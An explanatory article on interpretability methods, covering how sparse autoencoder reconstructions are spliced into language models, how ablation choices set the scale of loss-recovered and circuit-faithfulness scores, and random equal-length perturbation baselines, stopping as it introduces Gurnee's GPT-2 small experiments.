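# Random perturbation baselines for testing whether reconstructed activations are faithful to a language model

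## What happens when a reconstruction is put back into a model

A random perturbation baseline is a control experiment in interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Several interpretability tools replace part of a language model's internal state with a simplified approximation. When researchers put the approximation back and let the model finish its computation, its predictions get worse. The approximation may have lost something important, or any change of that size might make the predictions similarly worse. To distinguish these explanations, researchers also move the original state the same distance in a random direction and compare how much worse the predictions get.

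Most of this work concerns sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which approximate a model's internal state as a sum of a few learned directions. The choice of random direction strongly affects the results. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) recounts that an early comparison found SAE errors to be "pathological", meaning more harmful than random changes of equal size, but that the effect disappeared when later researchers drew their random changes differently.

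### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token at each position. It does this by passing a list of numbers for each position through a stack of layers. The list at one layer and position is called an activation, written $x$ here. An activation is a vector, so it has a length and a direction.

In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, the layers share a running sum. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls it the residual stream. It starts as a vector that represents the token, and each layer computes something from the current sum and adds the result to it. An activation from the middle of the stream therefore contains everything the earlier layers have added at that position. The vector has hundreds of numbers in small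 models and tens of thousands in large ones. It has 768 in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers in this area still use constantly.

The individual numbers in an activation need not mean anything. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, together with the matrices that act on it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. So researchers look for meaningful directions rather than meaningful coordinates.

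### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation

An SAE is a small network that someone trains separately, on activations collected from a finished language model. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe the approximation it aims for:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a direction of length one from a learned dictionary, $f_i(x)$ is the amount of that direction present in $x$, and $b$ is a constant vector. The dictionary usually has many more directions than $x$ has coordinates, but only a few of the amounts are above zero for any one token. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can name.

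Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard version as two steps, an encoder and a decoder:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre}) + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\, z + b_{pre}$$

The encoder subtracts a constant from the activation, computes one score for every dictionary direction, and sets negative scores to zero (that is all ReLU does). The decoder multiplies each direction by its score, adds them up and restores the constant. The result $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts the matrices and constants to minimise

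$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared distance between activation and reconstruction. The second is the sum of the scores, which pushes most of them to zero; $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy to give up for sparsity. Gao and colleagues prefer a variant called TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest scores, zeroes the rest and needs no second term. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained TopK SAEs with four dictionary directions per coordinate and $k = 64$. For GPT-2 small, that makes 3,072 directions, of which at most 64 contribute to any given reconstruction.

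The sparsity term also shrinks the reconstruction. Take an activation that lies exactly along one dictionary direction, with true amount $a$. The loss is $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is smallest at $z = a - \lambda/2$ when $a > \lambda/2$. The reconstruction is therefore too short by $\lambda/2$, even though its direction is correct. TopK avoids this bias, but 64 directions still cannot rebuild most activations exactly.

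### Splicing and the error vector

Splicing is the procedure for finding out what that error does to the model.

1. Run the model on a text and record the activation $x$ at the chosen layer and position.
2. Compute the reconstruction $\hat{x}$.
3. Run the model on the same text again, and overwrite $x$ with $\hat{x}$ when the computation reaches that point.
4. Let the remaining layers finish and compare the predictions from the two runs.

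Researchers often replace $x$ with its reconstruction $\hat{x}$ at every position in the text at once. In the residual stream this is a severe test, because the later layers receive only what the reconstructions preserve from the earlier ones. If $\hat{x}$ equalled $x$ everywhere, the runs with and without the replacement would match exactly and the damage would be zero.

The error vector is $e = \hat{x} - x$, and its length is $\varepsilon = \lVert e \rVert$. Some authors, including Engels and colleagues, define it as $x - \hat{x}$, which reverses its direction but doesn't change its length. The errors tend to point in systematic directions, unlike random noise. In SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, Engels and colleagues could predict between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector from a linear function of the original activation, depending on the SAE.

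SAE training reduces $\varepsilon$, but $\varepsilon$ alone is not enough to evaluate a reconstruction. Squared error measures how far a reconstruction is from the original activation. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) observes that it does not directly measure whether a given piece of information can still be predicted from the reconstruction. Delisle and Tan report the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the average of $\varepsilon^2$ divided by the variance of the activations. Their SAEs leave 0.4% unexplained in GPT-2 and 6.7% in Gemma-2-9B, yet splicing in the reconstructions does practically the same damage to both models.

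Part of that contrast is an artefact. One direction carries about 97% of the variance in GPT-2's middle layer, and the SAE reproduces it almost perfectly, which makes the percentage look better. With each model's dominant direction left out, the figures are 14% and 22%. Even then, the size of the error is a poor guide to how much damage splicing does. Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B have similar errors, at 28% and 26%, but splicing does 2.7 times as much damage in Pythia.

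Sparse autoencoders can also be trained to reduce this damage directly. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, added a term to the training objective that penalizes changes in the model's predictions, and used it only for the last 25 million training tokens. This removed 20–50% of the loss added by the reconstructions, so much of that added loss was not an unavoidable result of sparsity.

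### Two measures of damage

Cross-entropy loss at one position is $-\ln p$, measured in nats, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The added loss from splicing is the loss of the spliced run minus the loss of the intact run, averaged over many positions. Delisle and Tan call it the splice cost.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the two predictions over the whole vocabulary. If $P$ is the intact model's distribution and $Q$ the spliced model's, then

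$$D_{KL}(P \,\Vert\, Q) = \sum_t P(t) \ln \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

These two measures can give completely different results. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of only three tokens, the text so far is "She ordered a cup of", and the next word is "tea".

| Token | Intact model, $P$ | Spliced model, $Q$ | $P \ln(P/Q)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
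| tea | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| coffee | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.330 |
| cocoa | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.110 |

The loss is $-\ln 0.6 = 0.511$ nats in both runs, so the added loss is zero. The KL divergence is 0.220 nats, because the spliced model swaps the probabilities of the second and third most likely tokens.

Added loss can be negative. If splicing raises "tea" to 0.7 and lowers "coffee" to 0.2, the loss falls by 0.154 nats, while the KL divergence is still positive, at 0.029. When added loss is averaged over a text, chance improvements like this cancel real harm elsewhere. This can't happen with KL divergence, because it is never negative.

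If the next tokens were drawn from the intact model's own distribution $P$, the expected added loss would equal the KL divergence. The two differ on human text because the model predicts it imperfectly. KL is the natural choice if the spliced model should behave like the original, including its mistakes. The argument for using loss is that some of the differences in how the two models divide probability among wrong tokens may be noise, which an interpretability tool doesn't need to reproduce.

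### Why the number needs a comparison

Suppose that splicing a reconstruction into a model raises the loss by 0.1 nats. This is realistic, since Delisle and Tan measured increases between 0.080 and 0.238 nats for their standard SAEs across nine models. An increase of 0.1 nats means that the probability of the correct token, taken as a geometric mean over positions, falls by about 10%. We can't tell from this number alone whether the result is good. Gao and colleagues also note that raw loss figures are hard to interpret on their own.

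One remedy is to compare the reconstruction with an ablation, which removes the information in the activation. Suppose the reconstruction raises the model's loss by 0.1 nats. If ablation raises it by 10 nats, the reconstruction has kept nearly everything the model was using, but if ablation raises it by only 0.12, the reconstruction has kept very little. The usual summary is loss recovered, the share of the gap in loss between the ablated and intact models that the reconstruction closes.

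The other remedy is to compare the SAE's error with a random displacement of length $\varepsilon$. If the random displacement raises the loss by 0.02 nats, the SAE's error does five times the damage of an arbitrary error of the same size, and its direction must be responsible. If the random displacement raises the loss by 0.3 nats, the SAE's error lies in a direction that has little effect on the model. An SAE can do well on the first comparison and badly on this one, since a reconstruction may keep most of the information and still err in an unusually harmful direction.

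Reading the random comparison correctly takes one fact about high-dimensional space, which is that two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. Fix one direction and draw a second vector $v$ of length one, with every direction equally likely. Choose coordinates so that the fixed direction is the first axis. The cosine of the angle between them is then just $v_1$. Because $v$ has length one,

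$$v_1^2 + v_2^2 + \dots + v_{768}^2 = 1,$$

and because no coordinate is special, each square averages $1/768$. The typical cosine is therefore about $1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.036$, where 0 is a right angle and 1 is perfect alignment. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, derived the full distribution of the angle, and in 768 dimensions it puts about 95% of random pairs within roughly four degrees of a right angle.

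A random displacement of length $\varepsilon$ typically moves the activation by only $0.036\,\varepsilon$ along any direction picked in advance. An error of the same length along that direction moves it by the full $\varepsilon$, about 28 times as far. This difference matters because the later layers are more sensitive to some directions than to others. If they were equally sensitive to every direction, the two displacements would have the same effect because their lengths are equal.

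Delisle and Tan give a rough idea of how much the effect of an edit on the loss depends on its direction. They replaced the component of GPT-2's activations along a single direction with its average value. This raised the loss by 0.80 nats for the direction of greatest variance and by 0.009 nats for random directions. The two edits also moved the activations by very different distances, so isolating the effect of direction requires holding the distance fixed.

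### Two meanings of "faithful"

A reconstruction is faithful, in the sense that splicing can test, if the model behaves the same with it as with the original activations. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues use a stricter meaning in their survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), where they reserve "mechanistic faithfulness" for explanations that identify computations the original model really uses. For an SAE, this would require the dictionary directions to be variables the model itself uses, not just convenient parts for assembling its activations. Bricken and colleagues were agnostic about whether models are composed of such features at all.

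Low damage does not show that a reconstruction helps us understand the model. Gao and colleagues give the extreme case of an infinitely large dictionary with an entry for every possible activation, which could reconstruct each one perfectly using a single active direction. Splicing in these reconstructions would do no damage, but we would learn nothing about the model from them.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. On Gemma-2-2B, an SAE trained on 5 million tokens preserved the model's predictions nearly as well as the reference did, yet only 2% of its features had a strict one-to-one match in the reference. With 50 million training tokens, 29% did. Dictionaries that differ this much can hardly both list the variables the model itself uses.

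Nobody knows the true directions in a real model, so Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, used synthetic data built from known directions, some of which tended to occur together. All 200 of the initial training runs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but the learned directions were mostly far from the true ones. The median best cosine was 0.5 to 0.7, below the 0.95 threshold for recovery. It is unclear how far this result applies to language models, but it shows that good reconstruction does not guarantee correct directions.

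Worse predictions also don't show that an SAE's dictionary is wrong. Even if the dictionary contained exactly the model's own variables, the standard sparsity penalty would make the reconstructions slightly shorter than the original activations, and splicing them in could make the model's predictions worse.

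## Choosing the ablated model that sets the scale

Loss recovered depends on three losses. Let $L_{\text{intact}}$ be the loss of the intact model, $L_{\text{abl}}$ the loss with the activation ablated, and $L_{\text{splice}}$ the loss with the reconstruction in place. Then

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{abl}} - L_{\text{splice}}}{L_{\text{abl}} - L_{\text{intact}}} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{splice}} - L_{\text{intact}}}{L_{\text{abl}} - L_{\text{intact}}}$$

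A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and one that does as much damage as the ablation scores 0%. The ablated loss, usually the highest of the three losses, therefore sets the zero point of the scale. The fraction on the right divides the loss added by splicing by the gap in loss between the ablated and intact models. That gap depends on how the researcher chose to ablate, not on the reconstruction.

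In an invented example, a model's intact loss is 3.3 nats. Splicing in an SAE's reconstruction of one layer's output raises the loss to 3.6, and using a cruder SAE raises it to 3.9.

| Ablated loss (invented) | Gap to intact model | First SAE, spliced loss 3.6 | Second SAE, spliced loss 3.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.3 | 7.0 | 96% | 91% |
| 6.3 | 3.0 | 90% | 80% |
| 4.3 | 1.0 | 70% | 40% |

The first SAE scores 96%, 90% or 70% depending on the floor, even though its reconstruction is the same in every row. The ranking of the two SAEs doesn't change. Both scores in a row are divided by the same gap, so the second SAE always falls short of 100% by twice as much as the first. Any of these floors works if the only goal is to compare SAEs on one activation in one model.

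Comparisons between layers, models or papers are less safe. Suppose that splicing adds 0.3 nats at layer A and 0.2 nats at layer B, and that replacing the activation with zeros adds 7 nats at A but only 2 at B. Layer A then has the better score, 96% against 90%. If replacing the activation with its mean adds 1 nat at either layer, the scores become 70% and 80%, and B is ahead. Converting a score $s$ from one floor to another requires both gaps, $G$ for the old floor and $G'$ for the new one:

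$$1 - s' = (1 - s)\,\frac{G}{G'}$$

Readers cannot do this conversion if a paper reports only the percentage. They need the three losses to redo the calculation with a different floor.

### Four ways to remove an activation

Zero ablation replaces the activation with a vector of zeros. This removes everything the activation held, including the part that is the same for every input, which later layers may rely on. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) repeats an earlier observation that the zero point is arbitrary. Nothing in training makes zero a neutral value, so some of the damage may come from giving later layers an unusual input rather than from removing information.

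Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over a reference set of inputs. This removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant. If the next word in every text in the set should be a person's name, the mean can still carry that information, which an average over general text would lose.

"Mean ablation" covers several operations. Three papers on circuits, the subsets of a model's components thought to carry out a task, each average over a different reference set. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) averages over the whole pretraining distribution. *Circuit Compositions* (Mondorf, Wold and Plank, 2024) averages over prompts for the task being studied and pools all token positions. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) averages over altered versions of the task's prompts, with a separate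 mean for each position.

Resample ablation replaces the activation with the one the model produced on a different input. Researchers also call this activation patching, especially when the other input is a minimally altered copy of the first. The replacement is at least a vector the model really produces, but it adds false information. If the text is about Paris and the replacement comes from a text about Rome, the later layers receive evidence for Rome, and the predictions may be worse than if those layers had received no evidence about the city.

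Resampling also moves the activation further than mean ablation does. Let $\sigma^2$ be the average squared distance of activations from their true mean, and replace an activation $x$ with the average $\bar{x}_n$ of $n$ others drawn independently from the same set. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x}_n \rVert^2 = \sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

The first term comes from the variation in $x$ and the second from the variation left in the average. Resampling is the case $n = 1$, with a typical squared distance of $2\sigma^2$. For mean ablation over a large set, this approaches $\sigma^2$. Resampling therefore moves the activation about 1.4 times as far as mean ablation over a large set, and a mean over a few prompts falls in between.

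Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson proposed in 2024, replaces the activation with a constant chosen to minimise the model's loss, in the definition that Li and Subramani give:

$$c^* = \arg\min_c \; \mathbb{E}\left[L(\text{model with } x \text{ replaced by } c)\right]$$

The zero vector and the mean are both constants, so neither can give a lower loss than $c^*$ on the data used to choose it. Resampling can't either when the ablation replaces a single activation, because its expected loss is an average over many constants, which can't be below the minimum. Optimal ablation therefore gives the lowest ablated loss of the four methods, which makes a high loss recovered hardest to achieve. But the optimised constant may unintentionally help the model by pushing it toward a good default answer, and each site needs a separate optimisation.

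A fifth option is to add Gaussian noise to the token embeddings and use the resulting activations. Miller and colleagues say that this, like zero ablation, is likely to take the model far from its usual states.

Replacing the whole residual stream with any constant damages the model severely. If every position holds the same vector, attention in the later layers can only average identical vectors, so the model outputs the same probabilities whatever the text was. The best fixed prediction is the overall frequency of each token, and its loss is the entropy of those frequencies. No constant can give a lower floor. If that entropy were 7 nats (again an invented figure), a reconstruction that raised the loss from 3.3 to 3.6 would score at least 92%. The floors in the table above can be lower because the ablation there removes only one layer's output.

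### A score of 98.2% and a tenth of the compute

Gao and colleagues raised this objection in 2024. They trained an SAE with 16 million dictionary directions on GPT-4's residual stream, five-sixths of the way through the model. Measured against zero ablation, the SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss. But when its reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute.

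Both numbers describe the same increase in loss. The first compares it with the increase from zeroing the residual stream, which is so large that even a poor reconstruction gets a high score. The second compares it with the training compute a developer would need to remove it. Gao and colleagues preferred the second number and put the first, 98.2%, in a footnote "for completeness".

Compute-equivalent loss needs a curve relating compute to loss for models trained in a similar way. Suppose the curve is $L(C) = a\,C^{-\alpha}$, where $C$ is training compute. Setting $L(C)$ equal to the spliced loss and solving for the share of the original compute gives

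$$\frac{C_{\text{splice}}}{C_{\text{intact}}} = \left(\frac{L_{\text{intact}}}{L_{\text{splice}}}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

With the invented losses of 3.3 and 3.6, the spliced model matches the loss of a model trained with 18% of the original compute if the exponent is 0.05, or 42% if it is 0.1.

This scale is appealing because it doesn't involve an ablated model. It also reflects how much compute a strong model needs to reduce its loss by the last few hundredths of a nat, which loss recovered doesn't show. But the result depends heavily on the curve, and a researcher who didn't train the model may not have one. A low figure can also suggest a larger increase in loss than there is. On a curve with an exponent of 0.05, a model with a tenth of the compute has a loss only 12% higher.

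Equal loss also doesn't mean equal behavior. A smaller model is usually somewhat worse at many things, whereas a bad reconstruction could leave most predictions unchanged and ruin a few. The compute figure and the percentage both average over this difference.

Researchers still haven't agreed on a floor. Of two 2026 papers, the SharedSAE paper sets the floor by replacing activations with their mean vector and the VASAE paper by replacing them with the zero vector, so 95% loss recovered in one isn't equivalent to 95% in the other.

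### KL divergence or loss

KL divergence can replace loss in all of this. The intact model has zero divergence from itself, so the formula shortens to

$$\text{KL recovered} = 1 - \frac{D_{KL}(\text{intact} \,\Vert\, \text{spliced})}{D_{KL}(\text{intact} \,\Vert\, \text{ablated})}$$

The floor matters here as much as before. Mondorf and colleagues avoid it by changing the measure. KL has no upper limit, which they consider unsuitable for comparing different tasks, so they report a normalised Jensen–Shannon divergence. This takes the average $M$ of the two distributions, measures how far each one lies from it, and rescales the result to run from 0 to 1:

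$$\text{JSD} = \frac{D_{KL}(P \,\Vert\, M) + D_{KL}(Q \,\Vert\, M)}{2 \ln 2}$$

In the earlier example, where the spliced model swaps the probabilities of "coffee" and "cocoa", this gives 0.075. The scale needs no ablated model, but it doesn't measure how much of the model's behavior depended on the activation.

For many comparisons between SAEs, KL and loss should agree. Gao and colleagues varied dictionary size while keeping the number of active directions fixed, and found that both measures closely followed a power law in the squared error. The relationship did not hold in other settings, such as when they changed the number of active directions after training.

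The case for KL is strongest when splicing in a reconstruction improves the model. *Prisma* (2025), which describes an open-source toolkit for interpreting vision models, reports that some SAE reconstructions lowered the model's loss. Such a reconstruction would score above 100% on loss recovered. Perhaps the SAE drops parts of the activation that were making the later layers' output worse. Whatever the cause, the model's behavior has changed, and KL counts that change as damage.

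One argument against KL is that an interpretability tool needn't preserve every output probability. If an SAE must use some of its few active directions to reproduce the exact odds of "coffee" against "cocoa", it has fewer left for whatever the researcher wanted to understand.

This argument is right about the goal, but it doesn't justify using loss. The next token in the test text determines which differences loss ignores, and that token has no particular connection to the researcher's question. If the question concerns one behavior, a measure of that behavior is better than loss or KL. KL is a reasonable default for a tool meant to stand in for the model in general.

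Even KL gives little weight to rare outputs. Suppose the intact model gives a warning token a probability of 1%, the spliced model gives it 0.1%, and the probabilities of the other tokens rise proportionally to make up the difference. The KL divergence is only 0.014 nats, although the spliced model produces the warning a tenth as often. Someone who cares about that warning has to measure its probability separately.

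### How the ablation decides what a circuit contains

A common test of a circuit is to keep its components, ablate all the others and see whether the model can still do the task. The choice of ablation then affects the scale of the score and also partly determines what the circuit has to do.

The best-known example is the indirect-object task. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues described a circuit for this in GPT-2 small in 2023. They measured the difference between the logits of the two names, where a logit is the score a model gives a token before turning scores into probabilities. When they replaced everything outside the circuit with its mean activation, the model kept 87% of its usual difference. They computed the means over sentences built from the same templates but with three unrelated names.

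Miller and colleagues repeated the test with small changes, the first of which was to ablate edges instead of nodes. The original test ablated nodes (the outputs of whole components), although Wang and colleagues had specified the circuit as a set of edges (the connections from one component to another). Ablating a node changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating an edge changes what only one component receives. Ablating the edges outside the circuit raised the scores substantially. At the token positions the circuit specifies, the median was well over 100%, and this version of the test best matched the original hypothesis.

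A score over 100% means that the circuit favors the right name more strongly than the full model does. One possible reason is that some of the ablated connections normally weaken this preference. In that case, the circuit is missing part of the mechanism, which could not be seen from the original score of 87%.

Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation. The difference was statistically significant for nodes ($p = 10^{-5}$) but not for edges. Ablating at every token position, rather than only where the circuit allows it, also consistently lowered the scores. Some combinations scored below 0%, meaning the circuit preferred the wrong name.

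The score also depended on how many sentences were averaged to compute the mean. Wang and colleagues had used about seven per template, and the score rose steadily as Miller and colleagues used more. If damage grows with distance, we would expect both this rise and the lower scores under resampling, given the factor of $1 + 1/n$ above. Distance only partly explains these results, because the content of the replacement changes as well.

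The score also depends on whether one averages before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1 (invented numbers). Averaging the differences first gives $2 / 2.25$, or 89%. Taking the percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives 75% and 200%, for a mean of 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues found that averaging the per-prompt percentages produced much higher scores, with a few prompts in the tens of thousands of percent. Dividing by a difference close to zero would produce such outliers. Loss recovered has the same weakness if someone computes it token by token.

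Miller and colleagues investigated which of these ablations finds the true circuit, using models whose algorithm is known because a compiler called Tracr built them from short programs. One program outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". The attention head in its compiled model uses only the token positions from the input.

Positions are the same for every input of a given length, so the connection looks unnecessary under resampling, which preserves them, but essential under zero ablation, which destroys them. Conmy and colleagues had tested three automatic circuit-finding methods on this model and a similar one. The methods used resampling or approximations to it, but the answer key came from zero ablation, and all three fell short. When the answer key was based on resampling and the methods were adjusted to work on edges, all three matched it perfectly.

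So even complete knowledge of the algorithm was not enough to identify a single circuit. Researchers still have to decide whether working out the positions is part of the task. For the indirect-object task, Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation if the circuit is meant to include the decision to output a name, and mean ablation if that decision is taken as given.

Mondorf and colleagues found a similar dependence in a model they trained themselves. It has about 58 million parameters and performs ten string-editing operations, such as copying or reversing a sequence. They searched for each operation's circuit twice, once with mean ablation and once with zero ablation. The two circuits were similar in size but differed in content, particularly for operations on a single string. For operations that combine two strings, the results were close.

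Random variation in the search is an unlikely explanation. Within either kind of ablation, the search reliably returned the same circuit when the random seed changed. For one operation, the circuits from five runs overlapped completely.

### Causal scrubbing and the case for the mean

Chan and colleagues proposed a stricter test called causal scrubbing in 2022. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues describe it as requiring an explanation of a circuit to meet two conditions.

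1. If the explanation treats two values of a component as equivalent, swapping one for the other must not affect performance. For instance, someone might claim that a neuron exceeds a threshold exactly when the token is a variable containing a string. Any value above the threshold that the neuron normally takes should then work as well as any other.
2. If the explanation calls a component irrelevant, the model must tolerate any value that the component takes on pretraining data.

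The full procedure also treats every path from input to output separately. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, and Miller and colleagues left out such tests because they are often intractable.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small transformers on Python code with nearly all the weights set to zero (about 99.9% in the sparsest models), so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then pruned each model to the smallest circuit that could do a simple task, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, and fixed each pruned component at its mean value over the pretraining data. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same pretraining loss.

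The researchers acknowledge that these circuits do not fully satisfy causal scrubbing. To test the first condition, they forced each component to take one of only two values, which worked for some tasks but not others. This test can fail even when the explanation is good, because a component can have more than two meaningful values. One component in a bracket-counting circuit has three, for text outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list. In their early experiments, the second condition was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

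Gao, Rajaram and colleagues defend mean ablation against two objections from Chan and colleagues. The first is that it can put a model into unnatural states and affect performance unpredictably. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues reply that unnatural values in irrelevant components matter only if the circuit depends on those components, and that they should then hurt performance far more often than help, which would make the circuits look worse than they are. The second objection is that using the mean removes variation the model may need. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues address this by ablating the circuit itself and confirming that performance collapses, which reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it.

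The reply about unnatural values is plausible, but the scores above 100% on the indirect-object task show that an ablation can also make a circuit look better than it is. A logit difference has no upper limit, so the comparison with task loss is imperfect. The reported loss also leaves out some of the damage, because Gao, Rajaram and colleagues rescale and shift the model's final logits after pruning to reduce the loss. They do this because the pruned models are often badly calibrated, but they are unsure whether it is principled in general.

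Their argument against activation patching is stronger. In one task, the model must follow a variable name with `.add` if the variable holds a set and `+=` if it holds a string. Each prompt has a partner that uses the same variable name and differs only in how the program first defines the variable.

The circuit has to copy that name to the right place to look up the type. Patching from the partner puts back an identical name, so a circuit without the copying step still passes. Mean ablation over the pretraining data removes the name and reveals that the step is missing. In their early experiments, patching made good scores easier to get and produced less satisfying circuits. A replacement that resembles the original too closely makes the test easy, even though it keeps the model in a natural state.

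### Comparisons that survive a change of ablation

Some results barely depend on the ablation. Li and Subramani studied circuits for six tasks in five models of up to 4 billion parameters. They asked whether the same components recur from one example of a task to the next, and whether ablating a task's circuit hurts that task more than others. Their main experiments used zero ablation. They allowed for the general harm of removing parts of a model by also ablating a random set of components, equal in number and type to the circuit but drawn from outside it:

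$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without random set} - \text{accuracy without circuit}}{\text{accuracy of intact model}}$$

They then repeated the ablations using means instead of zeros. For circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP blocks (the two kinds of sublayer in a transformer), the drops in accuracy under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.97. Switching to mean ablation raised average necessity from 0.56 to 0.59 with one method of finding circuits and from 0.11 to 0.14 with the other. With the first method, the circuits were hardly specific to their tasks under either kind of ablation. Ablating a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating other tasks' circuits did when using zeros, and by 1.6 points more when using means.

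Circuits made of individual neurons changed a little more, but the main conclusions held. The specificity gap for these circuits rose from 29.4 to 36.1 points with the first method, and their necessity fell by about 0.1 in the two Llama models with the second.

The repeat did not cover the recurrence of components. That score counts how many components the circuits for individual examples share, so it involves no ablation at the evaluation stage, but it does depend on how the circuits are found. Both methods estimate the effect of replacing a component without replacing each one, yet their circuits for the same task shared on average only 0.23 of all the components in either. The first method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56. In this study, the search method mattered more than the choice between zero and mean ablation.

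These results were much steadier than the indirect-object scores, probably because necessity compares two ablations of the same kind. If zeros do extra harm because they are unnatural, they also do it to the random set, so much of the effect cancels. This cancellation doesn't happen when the score is a percentage of the intact model's performance.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) re-examined the indirect-object circuit to look for backup components, which take over when others fail. Three attention heads normally move the right name to the output. Ablating all three lowers the logit difference, initially 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating one component at a time therefore underestimates the contribution of both groups.

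Their method, CoAx, measures the effect of ablating each head twice, first in the intact model and then with the three main heads already ablated. It ranks heads by how much the effect grows. They compared this with ranking heads by a single ablation in the intact model, and tried four replacements for the ablated activations: zeros, the mean, a resampled activation, and Gaussian noise with the same mean and spread as real activations. Each score below is the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so 0.5 is chance.

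| Replacement | Single ablation | CoAx |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.603 | 0.941 |
| Mean | 0.753 | 0.974 |
| Resample | 0.691 | 0.961 |
| Gaussian | 0.699 | 0.963 |

CoAx has the best score in every row. Its score varies by 0.033 across the four replacements, compared with 0.150 for single ablation. Results varied far less than that across four sets of prompts, with standard deviations below 0.02. A researcher who tried only zeros might conclude that single ablation is nearly useless for finding backups, although it is moderately informative with the mean. For the two random replacements, Gong and colleagues drew one vector per head and used it in both measurements, so that a change of vector couldn't be mistaken for a change in the head's importance.

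The choice of output measure still made a difference. In a further test, they removed the three main heads with eight suspected backups, and compared the result with that of removing the three main heads with the eight documented backups. On the logit difference, the suspected backups from CoAx and those from a variant of it gave results equally close to that of the documented backups, at a distance of 0.99. In KL divergence over the whole vocabulary, the variant was closer, at 0.07 against 0.17 for CoAx.

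## The equal-distance random test and what it first showed

The simplest way to test whether a reconstruction's error is more harmful than another error of the same length is to compare it with an isotropic perturbation, a random displacement of that length that is equally likely to point in any direction. No choice of ablation can show this.

### Drawing a random displacement of the same length

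For one token, the test goes as follows.

1. Compute the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ and the length $\varepsilon$ of its error.
2. Draw a vector $g$ with one coordinate for each coordinate of $x$, each an independent sample from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
3. Rescale $g$ to length $\varepsilon$ and add it to the activation:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert}$$

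4. Splice in $x'$ and measure the KL divergence from the intact model's predictions.
5. Do the same with $\hat{x}$ and compare the two divergences.

Suppose activations had three coordinates and the error were $(2, -1, 2)$, which has length 3. If the random draw $g$ is $(1.2, -0.4, 0.3)$, which has length 1.3, multiplying it by $3/1.3$ gives a displacement of about $(2.77, -0.92, 0.69)$, also of length 3. The draw is Gaussian because its probability density is proportional to $e^{-\lVert g \rVert^2/2}$, which depends only on the length of $g$, so every direction is equally likely. Drawing each coordinate uniformly between −1 and 1 would favor directions toward the corners of a cube.

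The error is longer for some tokens than for others, so each token needs its own $\varepsilon$. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) matches lengths very strictly in an experiment on transferring operations between symbolic domains, with 32 random directions for each case. A random control was accepted only if its length, stored as a 16-bit number, matched the length of the real displacement in every bit. The experiment also included replacements that should change nothing, such as adding zero or overwriting an activation with itself, to check that the patching code didn't alter the output.

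The null hypothesis is that the SAE's error changes the model's output no more than a displacement of the same length in a uniformly random direction. If so, the average KL divergence after splicing in reconstructions, divided by the average after random displacements, should be about 1. A ratio above 1 means that the later layers are unusually sensitive to the directions of the SAE's errors.

This hypothesis concerns damage, not whether the errors look random. The partly predictable errors that Engels and colleagues found could still be harmless.

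### Gurnee's experiments on GPT-2 small

Wes Gurnee ran this test in March 2024, using SAEs that Joseph Bloom had trained on the residual stream of GPT-2 small. Each had 24,576 dictionary directions, or 32 per coordinate. The text was about 2 million tokens long, split into 16,000 sequences of 128 tokens. In the main experiment Gurnee altered one layer at a time, at every position in the sequence.

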